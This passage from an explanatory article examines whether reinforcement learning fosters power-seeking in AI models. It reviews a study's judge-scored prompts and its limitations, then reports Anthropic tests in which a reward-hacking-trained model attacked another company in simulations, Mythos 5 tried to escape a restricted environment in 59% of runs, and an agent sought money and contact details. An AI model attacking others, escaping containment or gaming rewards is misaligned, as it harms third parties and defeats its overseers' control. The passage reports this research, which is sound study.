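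The figures are rough. With only 76 prompts, one answer changes the result by 1.3 percentage points. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of answers on average but on only 55% at the peak, so the height of the peak is especially uncertain. For the overall fall, Alparslan and colleagues report p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the body of the paper. All four are below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

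A more serious limitation is that the test scores what a model writes, not what it does. Some prompts practically ask for instrumental reasoning. In one, the model is organising a climate conference and must describe its plans for dealing with sceptics, including steps that people might not notice. A model that answers may just be following instructions. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, very roughly 750 words. If later copies of the model reasoned at greater length, they may have reached fewer conclusions for the judge to score.

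The study is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning of any kind steadily builds a general drive for power. It also suggests that imitation matters, because a quarter of the answers were already instrumental before reinforcement learning began. But it provides little evidence about planning for a task. Solving maths problems gives a model no reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, so training on them probably wouldn't reinforce either behaviour.

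Training on flawed tasks may have the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that its models learned to cross boundaries partly through reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in a training task to earn reward without doing what the designers intended. It built a simulated exercise in which a model could succeed only by attacking another company. None of the eight released models it tested attacked the company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit faulty tasks did so in 38% of runs.

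Anthropic also tried adding training tasks that reward appropriate behaviour, including impossible tasks in which a model earned reward only by accepting failure. A copy of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

These results suggest that learned habits explain more of the agents' behavior than the choice between useful and useless shortcuts might imply. Training can teach a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle, or to stop. In Anthropic's tests of tasks that agents couldn't complete without leaving a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. A model that keeps going still has to find a way forward, and the search for money, a phone number and an email address suggests that it can do so by reasoning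 about means.
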